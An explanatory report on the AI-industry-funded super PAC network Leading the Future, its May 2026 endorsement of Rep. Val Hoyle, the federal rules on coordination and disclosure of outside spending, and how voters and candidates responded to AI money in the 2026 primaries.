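# Rep. Val Hoyle and Leading the Future's endorsement in May 2026

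## Leading the Future and the rules for outside campaign money

On 8 May 2026 Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by investors and executives in artificial intelligence (AI), endorsed three Democratic members of the US House of Representatives: Val Hoyle of Oregon, Ritchie Torres of New York and Rob Menendez of New Jersey. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future wants one federal AI policy in place of separate state laws. Hoyle's first reply to a reporter distanced Hoyle from the group, but friendlier statements followed within days. By the autumn the group's support had become an issue in Hoyle's re-election campaign. The group's structure and the federal rules for outside campaign money determine how much of that support Hoyle accepted and how much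 Hoyle could not decline.

### Founders, leaders and money

Leading the Future registered on 15 August 2025 with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law. The public learned of it ten days later, from reports such as SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reproduces the launch announcement, in which the organizers said more than $100 million was "already committed" and listed their supporters. These were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, founded by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman; Ron Conway, who invests in start-ups through SV Angel; Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir;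 and the AI company Perplexity.

Two strategists, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, run Leading the Future. Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo when Cuomo was governor of New York. Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for Republicans. Vlasto also speaks for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that Leading the Future hoped to match Fairshake's success. In 2024, Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto skeptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary.

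Reported totals for the new group vary considerably, partly because some include money pledged but not yet received. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC on 30 January, covers the period from the group's founding to 31 December 2025. The group took in $50.3 million, about half of the launch figure. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, which the filing attributes equally to the firm's two founders. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each, Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest. The group held $39.3 million at the end of the year.

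Leading the Future raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles FEC data, puts the total raised since the group's founding at $75.5 million as of 31 March 2026, with $51.1 million on hand. That was the latest public cash figure when the group endorsed Hoyle. The next figure, released in July, was $31.5 million at the end of June, after the group had moved $20 million to its affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

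Two larger totals also appeared that spring, and neither matches the filings. In April the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but federal filings through March account for roughly $76 million. The rest may be in the network's nonprofit or in state committees, or it may consist of pledges; the federal filings don't show which. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, put the network's funding at more than $125 million. Its *Complaint* (2026) reaches that figure by counting the same $50 million twice, once as money from Andreessen Horowitz and once as $25 million from each of the firm's founders.

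The backers also gave very unequal amounts, although news stories tend to name them together. Disclosed contributions through the end of March 2026 included $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $25 million from the Brockmans, and less than $1 million from everyone else combined. Lonsdale gave $250,000 through a company, and Conway gave $500,000. Both gave to affiliates rather than to Leading the Future itself, and the affiliate that received Conway's money later paid for the ads supporting Hoyle. OpenAI as a company does not appear among the donors.

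### One network, four organizations

Leading the Future, the parent super PAC, buys no election ads itself but funds two super PACs that do, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Each received $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in February 2026. The Campaign Legal Center notes that their websites describe their missions in almost identical words, with the party names swapped. Vlasto signs Think Big's reports as its treasurer. By mid-October 2026 Think Big had raised $25 million, and Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) traces all but Conway's $500,000 to Leading the Future. An Oregon voter who saw an ad for Hoyle would therefore have seen Think Big's unfamiliar name in the disclaimer, though almost all the money came from Leading the Future.

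All three super PACs must tell the FEC who gives to them and whom they pay. On 5 May 2026, three days before the Hoyle endorsement, the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC accusing two of them, Think Big and American Mission, of concealing whom they really paid. Think Big had reported spending $6.7 million by then, almost 97 percent of it through a single company, Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had sent about 94 percent of its money to another, Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies were formed on 30 October 2025, list mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and have no website. The Campaign Legal Center argues that they are clearing houses and that the super PACs should have named the firms that made and placed the ads. These are an advocacy group's allegations, not findings by the commission, and they do not concern the disclosure of donors.

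The fourth organization, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit and, unlike the super PACs, does not have to disclose its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described its task as advertising on issues in Congress and the states, while the super PACs worked on elections. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy* (2025) reported that the network began a $10 million campaign in November 2025 for a national policy that would override state laws, with Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, as its spokesman. Leading the Future's filing records a $500,000 donation to the nonprofit in October 2025, but the sources of the rest of its budget are not public. Build American AI also sends questionnaires to candidates, and Hoyle filled one out.

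### What the group wants

The network's central demand is preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides or blocks state laws on AI. Congress could replace those laws with a demanding national standard or a weak one, or it could forbid the states to act and put nothing in their place. It came close to the last option in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a budget bill, with support from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI. The Senate removed the moratorium after opposition from both parties. In the spring of 2026, the White House sent congressional leaders a framework that again urged them to override state laws, this time in favor of a "minimally burdensome national standard," The Texas Tribune reported.

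Leading the Future says it supports regulation at the national level. It argues that a company whose product works the same way in every state should not have to follow fifty sets of rules, and that such a patchwork slows American firms in competition with China. When the group endorsed Hoyle, Torres and Menendez, Vlasto told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that its candidates would pass a "strong and smart national regulatory framework" that creates jobs and protects children, users and communities.

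Critics see an effort to avoid regulation altogether. The Campaign Legal Center writes of investors who want AI "largely unregulated," and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an online map of the network's money, describes the single federal framework as a way to head off stronger state rules on consumer protection and liability. In April 2026, several advocacy organizations wrote to urge a group of Democrats to refuse the super PAC's support. A rival operation, Public First, has $20 million from the AI company Anthropic. It too combines a nonprofit, Public First Action, with separate super PACs for each party, but it wants to preserve states' authority over AI, protect whistleblowers at AI companies and require developers of advanced systems to report on their work in advance.

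The critics overstate their case if they mean that the group backs only opponents of regulation. All three Democrats it endorsed on 8 May had said that AI needs regulating, for reasons that ranged from privacy to jobs. But the group has said little about what federal law should contain. In its launch announcement, it warned against "unduly constraining or delaying AI development" and named no safeguards, and in May Vlasto named people to protect but no rule that would protect them. Much then depends on Congress, where hundreds of AI bills had stalled by the spring of 2026. If Congress blocked state laws and passed nothing else, there would be less regulation, whatever the group intended, but a strong federal statute would answer most of the critics' objections.

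### How a super PAC helps a candidate

The process usually starts with a questionnaire. The best-documented example from this election is from Public First Action, which opposes Leading the Future. It asked candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general for their positions on transparency, the protection of children and the effects of AI on work, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Answering such questions is legal even if the sender's affiliates later buy ads. Under a safe harbor described in the FEC's *Coordinated communications*, a candidate's reply to an inquiry about policy positions does not count as coordination, as long as it does not discuss the campaign's plans, projects, activities or needs. A candidate who also told the group which voters the campaign was failing to reach would lose that protection.

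The group may then endorse the candidate. An endorsement is only a public statement of support and costs nothing. A candidate can decline to seek an endorsement, leave it off the campaign website or reject it in public, but cannot stop the group from announcing it.

The outside money takes the form of independent expenditures, which urge a vote for or against a candidate and are made without that candidate's control or cooperation. The law does not limit their size. AI-linked super PACs spent $292,418 supporting Hoyle in her Democratic primary, according to Citation Needed's count.

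The FEC treats such an ad as coordinated, rather than independent, only if it meets all three parts of a test. An ad meets the first part, payment, if somebody other than the candidate or the campaign paid for it. It meets the second, content, if it expressly asks for votes, or if it names a House candidate in that candidate's district within 90 days of an election. A super PAC's ad for a candidate shortly before a primary will routinely meet both, so in practice the outcome depends on the third part, conduct. This part requires no formal agreement. An ad meets it if the campaign asked for the ad or agreed to a proposal for it, if the campaign took a material part in decisions about its content, audience or timing, or if the two sides had a substantial discussion in which the spender learned of the campaign's plans or needs. An ad can also meet it if a shared vendor or former campaign employee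 passes such information to the spender.

However, a super PAC may use information from a candidate's speeches, press releases or website, because most of the conduct standards do not apply to public information. A campaign can therefore make its wishes fairly clear without speaking to the people who buy the ads.

A coordinated ad counts as an in-kind contribution, a gift of a service to the campaign. Contributions are the only kind of help a candidate can refuse outright, by not accepting the money or by returning it, but super PACs may not make them. A candidate who says "I took no money from this group" is therefore describing what the law requires of every candidate, which doesn't show whether the candidate welcomed the group's ads. Candidates cannot refuse an independent expenditure, because the power to stop it would give them the control that the law forbids. They can still object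 publicly and ask the group to stay away. They have the most say at the beginning, when they decide whether to fill out the questionnaire.

Scholars of campaign finance differ on what a group gains from this kind of spending. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the AI super PACs pick candidates who already agree with them: "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits." Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, thought the effect would reach further, because members of Congress who see an industry spend heavily once may be afraid to cross it later. Both views could be true, and under either one a super PAC could find it worthwhile to spend on an incumbent who was likely to win anyway.

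### Reporting deadlines before an election

The last step is disclosure. The FEC's *Independent expenditures* says that, up to the 20th day before an election, a committee whose independent expenditures in a race total $10,000 or more must report them within 48 hours. After that day, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. These rapid reports do not cover the final 24 hours before the election. A 48-hour report is due by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the second day after the public can first see the ad, and a 24-hour report by the same time on the first day, regardless of when the committee pays for the ad. Spending for a candidate and spending against that candidate's opponent count toward the same threshold.

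For example, Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) from 14 February lists two digital advertising expenses, $113,611.11 and $11,111.11, about Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and House candidate who had co-written an AI law and whom the network opposed. The form gives the dates, the payee (Lantern Production Consultants) and a running total of $1.2 million for the race, but it does not list Think Big's donors. A reader has to find Leading the Future in the committee's regular reports and then look up Leading the Future's own reports.

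Oregon held its primary on 19 May 2026, eleven days after the endorsement. According to the FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods*, the 24-hour rule applied there from 30 April to 17 May, so an ad for Hoyle that cost $1,000 or more and first ran on the day of the endorsement had to be publicly reported by the end of the next day. Torres and Menendez faced later primaries, on 23 June in New York and 2 June in New Jersey, and the slower 48-hour rule still applied to both races on 8 May.

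## How candidates and voters received AI money before May 2026

By 8 May 2026, when Leading the Future endorsed Hoyle, Torres and Menendez, its affiliates had already spent heavily in primaries in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois. Four of the five candidates they supported in the March primaries had won. But opponents had begun to attack candidates over AI money, even those who wanted more regulation. A coalition of advocacy groups had also publicly asked five House Democrats to reject Leading the Future's support.

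### The March primaries

Texas and North Carolina voted on 3 March and Illinois on 17 March. American Mission paid for the ads in the Republican races and Think Big for those in the Democratic ones. The sums below come from Transformer's tracker.

| Candidate | Primary | Spending in support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober | Texas 10th District, Republican | $747,550 | Won |
| Jessica Steinmann | Texas 8th District, Republican | $511,025 | Won |
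| Laurie Buckhout | North Carolina 1st District, Republican | $509,067 | Won |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | Illinois 2nd District, Democratic | $1.43 million | Lost |
| Melissa Bean | Illinois 8th District, Democratic | $1.14 million | Won |

The network thus spent more on two Democrats than on three Republicans, with less success. All five ran in districts that one party is very likely to win, where the primary often decides who takes the seat. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described the three Republican wins as "all but guaranteeing" the industry new allies in Congress. Leading the Future also counted Illinois among its successes. Moffatt told Fox News that "our recent success across other primaries" had allowed the group to expand into more races.

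The Republican wins are weak evidence of how voters feel about AI money, because few voters would have known about it. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Its ad called Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China." An ad for Steinmann promised to "promote and advance American innovation," support the police and lower the cost of living. Most of the AI super PACs' ads in Texas did not mention AI. Polls at the time showed that most voters were skeptical of it and opposed data centers near their homes.

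American Mission also began spending on two Texas races after the first round. It spent $129,367 on Jace Yarbrough, who became the nominee when the second-place finisher withdrew from the runoff. It spent $578,986 on Tom Sell, who had won 40 percent in March and faced a runoff on 26 May.

The Illinois ads also said little about their sponsors' industry. Matt Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*, found that the AI and cryptocurrency groups mostly promised to fight the Trump administration and support liberal policies. In Illinois, however, the spending itself became a "lightning rod." Jackson, a former congressman, published an opinion piece in January on the benefits of AI, and Think Big spent money on his race within weeks, according to Heartland Signal's *Donna Miller projected to win Illinois 2nd District seat*.

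Other factors explain Jackson's defeat better than AI money does, although it is the result that the industry's critics cite most readily. He had pleaded guilty in a campaign finance case in 2013, and Weigel (2026), in *Big-spending Democratic PACs see mixed results in Illinois*, judged that voters had not forgiven him. The winner, Cook County commissioner Donna Miller, also had far more outside help. Affordable Chicago Now spent more than $4 million promoting her, as Capitol Fax's *Catching up with the congressionals* (2026) noted. That group has reported ties to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), the pro-Israel lobby. Voters who wanted to protest against big outside spending could choose state senator Robert Peters, who campaigned against AI, crypto and AIPAC money and had Bernie Sanders's endorsement, but he finished a distant third.

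Brown also reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's super PAC for Democrats, spent about $1 million against Jackson. This appears to be a mistake, because Transformer records no AI money against Jackson and Citation Needed lists Think Big as the only AI-focused committee active in the state's federal races.

Bean's victory is just as hard to attribute to Think Big. Elect Chicago Women, another group with reported AIPAC ties, spent $4 million on the race, and a crypto super PAC spent $557,000 supporting Bean, according to Roll Call (2026). Weigel adds that candidates further to the left split the vote. Think Big's support was not enough to save a damaged candidate, but it did not prevent Bean, a stronger one, from winning.

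### Kendrick and the Meta super PAC

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has its own political committees for state elections, separate from Leading the Future. Follow the Money IL's compilation of state filings, *Making Our Tomorrow*, shows that Meta was the only donor to the Illinois committee of that name. Meta gave $750,000 on 12 February, and the committee had spent $561,032 by 9 March. The columnist Rich Miller reported in *Unprecedented independent expenditures in state races* (2026) that $230,000 went to support Paul Kendrick, a Democrat running for an open seat in the state House.

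Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* says that Meta's support became "toxic" in Illinois state races, and that Kendrick told the Chicago Tribune he did not want the committee's support. The Chicagoland Journal's *Palecek Campaign Targets Braun* reported that Demi Palecek issued a press release about her opponent Adam Braun, another beneficiary, and his help from the "MAGA billionaire" Mark Zuckerberg and from gambling interests. But Kendrick won his four-way primary with 47.8 percent of the vote, more than twice the runner-up's share, according to Ballotpedia's *Paul Kendrick*. That margin gives no sign that voters punished him for ads he had not asked for.

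It is also unclear whether AI was the main objection. Meta had other interests in the state. In February, Governor JB Pritzker proposed a fee on social media companies that would raise about $200 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pritzker Pitches Social-Media Fee in Illinois Budget Plan* (2026). A candidate could have had good reasons to avoid Meta without any view on AI. Kendrick did show that a Democrat could publicly reject such support and still win, although the ads ran anyway.

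### Attacks on candidates who favored regulation

Voters and activists seem to have objected to more than the industry's wish for light regulation. Money from Public First, which wants stronger rules, also appears to have caused trouble for Representative Valerie Foushee in her primary in North Carolina's 4th District. Foushee faced Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner running to her left. Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1.6 million supporting Foushee, nearly all of it in the last ten days, and outside groups on both sides together spent more than $4.4 million, according to Michigan Public's *Nida Allam concedes to Valerie Foushee in closely-watched primary* (2026).

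Residents of the district were already arguing about AI when the money arrived. Dayen (2026) reported in The American Prospect that a developer had proposed a large data center near the town of Apex, and that hundreds of residents had signed an open letter asking the candidates to oppose it and to reject super PAC money from the AI industry. A high school student asked Foushee in person whether she would accept such money, and she did not answer. Allam held a press conference in Apex, where she called higher electricity prices "an AI tax on our power" and accused the industry of getting involved in the election to improve its image. Foushee did not support the data center either, but said the decision was up to local leaders.

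Foushee also co-chaired the House Democrats' commission on AI. Dayen saw at least the appearance of a conflict of interest, since a leading AI company was helping to pay for ads for someone who would shape the party's AI policy. Foushee's campaign had meanwhile updated the "red box" on its website, which presented her as a candidate who "can't be bought." Campaigns use red boxes to publicly signal their preferred message to super PACs, which the coordination rules allow.

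In her last ad, Allam went further and told voters that Foushee's ads came from "the same AI corporation who powered Trump's attacks on Iran," according to The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026). She did not mention Public First's position on regulation. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran the weekend before the primary, and the US military had reportedly used Anthropic's AI model, Claude.

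Foushee beat Allam by about 1,200 votes in the NC-04 Democratic primary. The unofficial count was 49.18 percent to 48.22 percent, according to *Allam concedes tight NC-04 Democratic primary to Foushee* (Zhu, 2026). Allam wrote, "The AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress." Foushee thanked constituents for rejecting "baseless attacks from out-of-state groups" and listed regulating AI among her priorities.

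With a margin that small, the ads may well have saved Foushee, and the attack on them may well have cost her votes. Allam did best among those who voted in person in Wake County, where the data center would be built, while Foushee led among early and postal voters. That is what one would expect if the attack worked, but a war had also begun shortly before late voters cast their ballots. The candidates also disagreed about Israel and immigration enforcement, and Allam presented herself as a younger, more combative alternative. Justice Democrats, a progressive group that supported Allam, released a poll in which 63 percent of the district's residents said data centers hurt their community, but the poll did not measure whether voters cared who had paid for Foushee's ads.

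Chris Cooper, a political scientist in North Carolina, doubted that AI money would become as damaging among Democrats as AIPAC money. He said in NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left* that AI money did not have the same negative connotation for the party's progressive wing. Foushee had sworn off AIPAC money the previous summer but made no such promise about AI money.

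Scott Wiener's case is a clearer test because Wiener supported AI regulation. Wiener, a California state senator running for Nancy Pelosi's House seat, was the main author of SB 53, a state law on AI transparency. Transformer reported that an opponent, Saikat Chakrabarti, still criticized Wiener over Public First's support. Some progressives make the same argument about the whole industry. The Nation (2026) accused the AI companies of each posing as "the good ones" while all of them opposed candidates who promised to take on the AI lobby, such as Allam.

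These attacks came from rival politicians and the left-wing press. They are weaker evidence than a change in votes, because they show only what a rival thought worth saying. Still, they strongly suggest that a candidate could not escape criticism by taking money only from the pro-regulation side. Some candidates concluded that it was better to take no AI money. In New York's 12th District, Jack Schlossberg advertised that he had accepted no AI PAC money, although Ron Conway, who funds Think Big, had donated to his campaign. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Leading the Future was spending in the same race to defeat Alex Bores, who lost in June.

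### The April letter to five Democrats

Leading the Future had endorsed sitting House Democrats before Hoyle. On 15 April, the watchdog group Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organizations wrote to five of them: Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam. The other organizations included groups working on children's online safety, disability rights and AI safety. Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026) reproduces their main arguments.

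The first was about the donors, whom the coalition called "Donald Trump's biggest backers." It wrote that these allies of the president, leaders of OpenAI, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz, were profiting from government contracts and from surveillance for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and that Democrats should not stand with them. The description fits some donors better than others. Palantir's Joe Lonsdale gave a tiny amount compared with Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, so the company was listed more because of its reputation among Democrats than its share of the money.

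Second, the coalition warned that the group's preemption agenda would wipe out state laws that protect children from dangerous AI products, protect workers, and stop companies from using personal data to set individual prices. How much protection people lost would depend on what, if anything, Congress replaced those laws with. San José Spotlight reported that the coalition also raised Colorado's 2024 law against bias and discrimination in companies' use of AI, and asked what the endorsement implied about Liccardo's view of such laws.

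Finally, the coalition cited polls in which large majorities in both parties worried about AI's effects on young people, jobs and privacy, and said that voters wanted stronger guardrails. In a separate statement the same day, Tech Oversight Project director Sacha Haworth said that voters favored, by two to one, letting states pass their own AI laws (Tech Oversight Project, 2026). Such figures show that preemption is unpopular in polls, but not how many people would vote against a member of Congress over an endorsement.

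Leading the Future did not respond when San José Spotlight asked about the letter. The group says it supports federal regulation, but it had not endorsed a specific bill, according to Transformer, and its nonprofit had voiced support for the White House framework.

Liccardo did not say whether he would reject the endorsement. A spokesperson said the office did not expect him to receive any money from the PAC, which is true of any candidate a super PAC supports. None of the five seems to have disavowed the group in the following month, since Transformer wrote in mid-May that Hoyle would have been the first to distance herself publicly from its endorsement. Gottheimer now had support from both sides of the AI industry's dispute, because Public First's super PAC had already bought $300,000 of ads for him.

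A Democrat who received the next endorsement from Leading the Future therefore had a precedent for staying silent, but none for publicly rejecting the group's support. Three weeks before the group endorsed Hoyle, the letter had also made it harder to plead ignorance by describing the group's funders and goals.

### Rising concern and the comparison with crypto

Transformer attributes the resistance to AI money to AI's growing importance to voters. It cites Blue Rose Research, a political consultancy, which found that AI had risen among voters' priorities faster than any other issue it tracks, including child care and climate change. Transformer adds that AI still ranked below many other issues, so it could rise quickly without deciding most people's votes. The article does not give the survey's method or dates, or AI's exact rank. After the March primary, Brian Gaines, a political scientist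 at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, said, "People are wary of the technology, but they don't know what to think yet."

The industry's donors had hoped for an easier reception. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reported in February that they were following the crypto industry's example, even as voters grew more worried about energy costs and jobs. The crypto super PAC Fairshake put close to $200 million into the 2024 elections and had broad success. According to Transformer, candidates could accept Fairshake's help with little pushback because voters cared much less about crypto than about household costs.

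The North Carolina primary supports this explanation. Allam linked AI to a particular building and to the electricity bills of residents near Apex. Challengers can rarely make such specific connections with crypto policy.

Illinois fits this explanation less well because crypto money met resistance there too. Fairshake and an affiliate spent about $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Senate primary, and Fairshake spent $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, who won a House primary, according to Roll Call's *Big spenders have mixed night in Illinois* (2026). Peters, whom Fairshake also attacked, told Semafor that its ads were "kind of insulting" to voters. If crypto was still a minor issue for most people, something else must have changed since 2024.

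Democrats may have become more hostile to outside money, especially from people they associate with Trump. Weigel reports that Daniel Biss, running for another Illinois House seat, badly damaged a rival backed by AIPAC's groups by pointing out that she took money from Trump donors. Palecek used the same argument against Braun, and the April coalition put it first in its letter. The argument could hurt a Democrat even in a district where few people think about AI policy. But Fairshake's defeats don't prove there was a backlash. Pritzker helped fund a super PAC that spent at least $12.2 million for Stratton, and Fairshake got the result it wanted in the race against Peters.

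Fairshake's 2024 record is also weak evidence of how much voters minded its money. It spent more than $40 million that year supporting incumbents on the two House committees that handled crypto legislation, according to The American Prospect (2026), and challengers rarely unseat incumbents, regardless of who pays for the ads. Hoyle, Torres and Menendez were also incumbents, so a primary win for any of them would not show that voters approved of Leading the Future's support.

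## The three Democrats endorsed on 8 May 2026

Leading the Future gave its three new endorsements exclusively to Axios, which published them on 8 May 2026. The group endorsed Val Hoyle in Oregon's 4th District, Ritchie Torres in New York's 15th and Rob Menendez in New Jersey's 8th. All three were sitting House members with primaries less than seven weeks away. Vlasto told Axios that the group hoped to build "a broad coalition of policymakers" who believed in "putting the politics and extremes aside."

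That explanation would fit most members of Congress. When Transformer asked about Hoyle, the group declined to say why it supported her, and Vlasto gave the same general statement. Outsiders can only infer the reasons from what the three members had said and done about AI, how secure their seats were and what the group spent on them. Hoyle is the most puzzling choice, because in late 2025 she attacked the policy the group wanted most.

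### Hoyle and the Oregon primary

Hoyle, who lives in Springfield, has held her seat since 2023. Her district runs along the coast from the Lincoln City area to the California border and inland to the Cascades, and includes Corvallis, Roseburg and Eugene. Before entering Congress, she was a state representative and Oregon's labor commissioner, the elected official who enforces the state's wage and workplace laws. Before that, she led the United Way of Lane County, a charity, and worked in the outdoor sports industry, according to *4th District Rep. Val Hoyle faces criticism on economy* (Hansen-White, 2026). Hoyle presents herself as someone who knows hardship. Her family relied on the social safety net when she was growing up, and she was the first in it to go to college.

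Much of Hoyle's support comes from organized labor. *Two Oregon Democrats are challenging U.S. Rep. Val Hoyle in May primary* (Maldonado, 2026) cites OpenSecrets data showing broad backing from unions of transportation, retail, grocery and construction workers. Many of these workers have reason to worry about automation, so Hoyle had more to lose than most Democrats from being associated with the AI industry.

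Transformer called the district a safe Democratic seat, which may be a little strong. Hoyle won it by just under eight percentage points in 2024, and her Republican opponent that year, the Air Force veteran Monique DeSpain, was running again. DeSpain was already attacking Hoyle for breaking Congress's stock trading rules. Hoyle blamed the violations on her husband's change of retirement plans and said she had paid the $200 penalty herself.

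The Democratic primary was much less of a risk. Hoyle's campaign had raised nearly $1 million since January 2025 and had just over $500,000 left at the end of March. Melissa Bird, the better funded of her two challengers, had raised about $54,300 and had $2,500 left.

Bird owns a small business in Corvallis that trains governments and nonprofits in leadership. She has a doctorate in social work and once lobbied for Planned Parenthood. She and Hoyle agreed on much, including impeaching Trump, abolishing Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and supporting Medicare for All. Bird mainly argued that Hoyle had done too little in office and had lost touch with people who were struggling.

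As evidence, Bird pointed to the money Hoyle accepted from political action committees (PACs) with corporate funding. Companies and unions can't give directly to a candidate for Congress, but the PACs they fund can, within limits. Bird said her own campaign took no corporate money. She made this criticism before the endorsement. Hoyle had chosen to accept the PAC contributions, but she could not turn down a super PAC's ads. Still, a voter who already disliked corporate PAC money was unlikely to care much about the distinction.

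The other challenger, Dan Bahlen of Eugene, had worked in behavioral health and had run for the same seat as a Libertarian in 2024. He had reported no fundraising. He wanted to house and employ homeless people and prepare the region for earthquakes.

AI seems to have played little part in the primary before 8 May. Transformer reported that Bird promised to do "everything I can" to fight data centers. But neither Hansen-White nor Maldonado, who profiled the race in the ten days or so before the endorsement, mentioned AI. They wrote about the cost of living, federal job cuts, health care and how hard Democrats should fight Trump.

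### Hoyle's record on AI before the endorsement

The best evidence of Hoyle's position on preemption is a letter she signed, dated 26 November 2025. The White House and its allies in Congress were trying to add a ban on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Representative Doris Matsui of California wrote the letter to the leaders of both chambers to object, and about 80 House Democrats signed it, including Hoyle and Menendez.

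Matsui (2025) and the other signers noted that the Senate had rejected a similar moratorium by 99 votes to 1 that summer. They argued that states had acted on deepfakes, scams and harmful chatbots while Congress had done nothing comparable. They praised California's SB 53 as a "common-sense framework" and cited a Utah law that requires some users of generative AI to disclose it. They also opposed a planned executive order that would set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and would withhold some federal broadband funds from states that kept them.

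Hoyle used harsher language, calling the defense-bill proposal "outrageous," a "Big Tech backroom deal" and "government overreach," according to Transformer. Leading the Future had supported the proposal.

However, Hoyle had not ruled out a national law. The signers of Matsui's letter objected to blocking state laws "without any meaningful federal alternative in place" and offered to work on "robust federal legislation." A member could hold that view and still vote for a federal law that overrode the states, provided it protected people enough. Hoyle's call for a federal framework in May therefore did not directly contradict her earlier attacks on preemption, but those attacks make it fair to ask what she would want in return for preemption.

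The Spokesman-Review reported that the House passed the defense bill in December without the proposed ban on state AI laws, as the ban's opponents wanted, but that Trump signed an executive order against such laws the next day.

Hoyle's other work on AI was narrower. Her staff told Transformer that she had cosponsored two bills against AI-generated election misinformation. They named one, the Securing Elections from AI Deception Act, which Representative Shontel Brown of Ohio introduced in June 2024. It would have banned using AI to deprive or defraud people of their right to vote and required disclaimers on AI-generated content. The Federal Trade Commission would have enforced it in federal, state and local elections, according to the Benton Institute's *Rep Shontel Brown Introduces Legislation to Protect Elections from AI Deception*. FastDemocracy's *Securing Elections From AI Deception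 Act* (2024) lists Hoyle and Torres as cosponsors, but not Menendez. The bill went to committee the day Brown introduced it and got no further.

This bill seems unlikely to have deterred Leading the Future, because it mainly targeted people who use AI to interfere with voting, rather than companies that develop AI, and would have set a single national rule.

Hoyle and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US labor unions, both opposed preemption. In its own letter against the defense-bill proposal, the AFL-CIO (2025) warned that preemption would let AI companies operate "without meaningful oversight or enforceable safeguards." It added that employers were already using AI to cut jobs and weaken workers' rights.

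A month earlier, the federation was promoting a new campaign called the Workers First Initiative on AI. The Stand's *Claiming workers' seat at the AI table* (2025) begins its account of the campaign with the Luddites, the English mill workers who smashed textile machines in the 19th century. It raises the question of what might have happened if they had been able to negotiate over the machines instead. Here, a "seat at the table" means that workers bargain over how employers use AI.

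Hoyle used the same phrase in May to explain why she would not ignore the industry. She also wrote on social media that she was working with the AFL-CIO to "give workers a seat at the table" and would not "let big tech corporations dictate the rules." PolicySoup's profile *Val T. Hoyle* shows that post among others from September 2026, four months after the endorsement. The labor movement was already using the phrase before May, and Hoyle, a former labor commissioner, would have known it, but the post is evidence only of what she did about AI after the endorsement.

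### Think Big's spending and ads for Hoyle

On the day of the endorsement, Leading the Future's super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, disclosed spending $275,555 to support Hoyle. The total was $292,419 when Transformer published its article the following week. Citation Needed gives the same figure, to within a dollar, for the whole primary, so the total rose no further.

Think Big had therefore committed about 94 percent of the money by the time the public heard of the endorsement. Oregon was under the 24-hour rule by then, so if Think Big filed on time, the first ads ran on 7 or 8 May. Think Big must have commissioned the ads and booked the space earlier, so the network had probably chosen Hoyle by the start of May at the latest. Oregon votes by mail and was due to start sending out ballots on 29 April, so some people may have voted before they saw an ad.

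This was a modest sum for the network, which had spent at least $509,000 on each of the five candidates it supported in the March primaries, but it was large for this race. Citation Needed reports that Hoyle raised $1.05 million and Bird raised $64,800, so Think Big spent more than a quarter of what Hoyle raised and about four and a half times what Bird raised. Citation Needed records no other outside spending in support of Hoyle.

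The money mattered more in other races. Wieder noted in *'I got crushed'*, a Los Angeles Times article from June 2026, that AI super PACs had outspent some of the candidates they were supporting. The title quotes Al Olszewski, who lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC with money from OpenAI's co-founder bought $877,000 of ads for his opponent. Hoyle did not need that kind of help, because she had about 200 times as much cash as Bird at the end of March.

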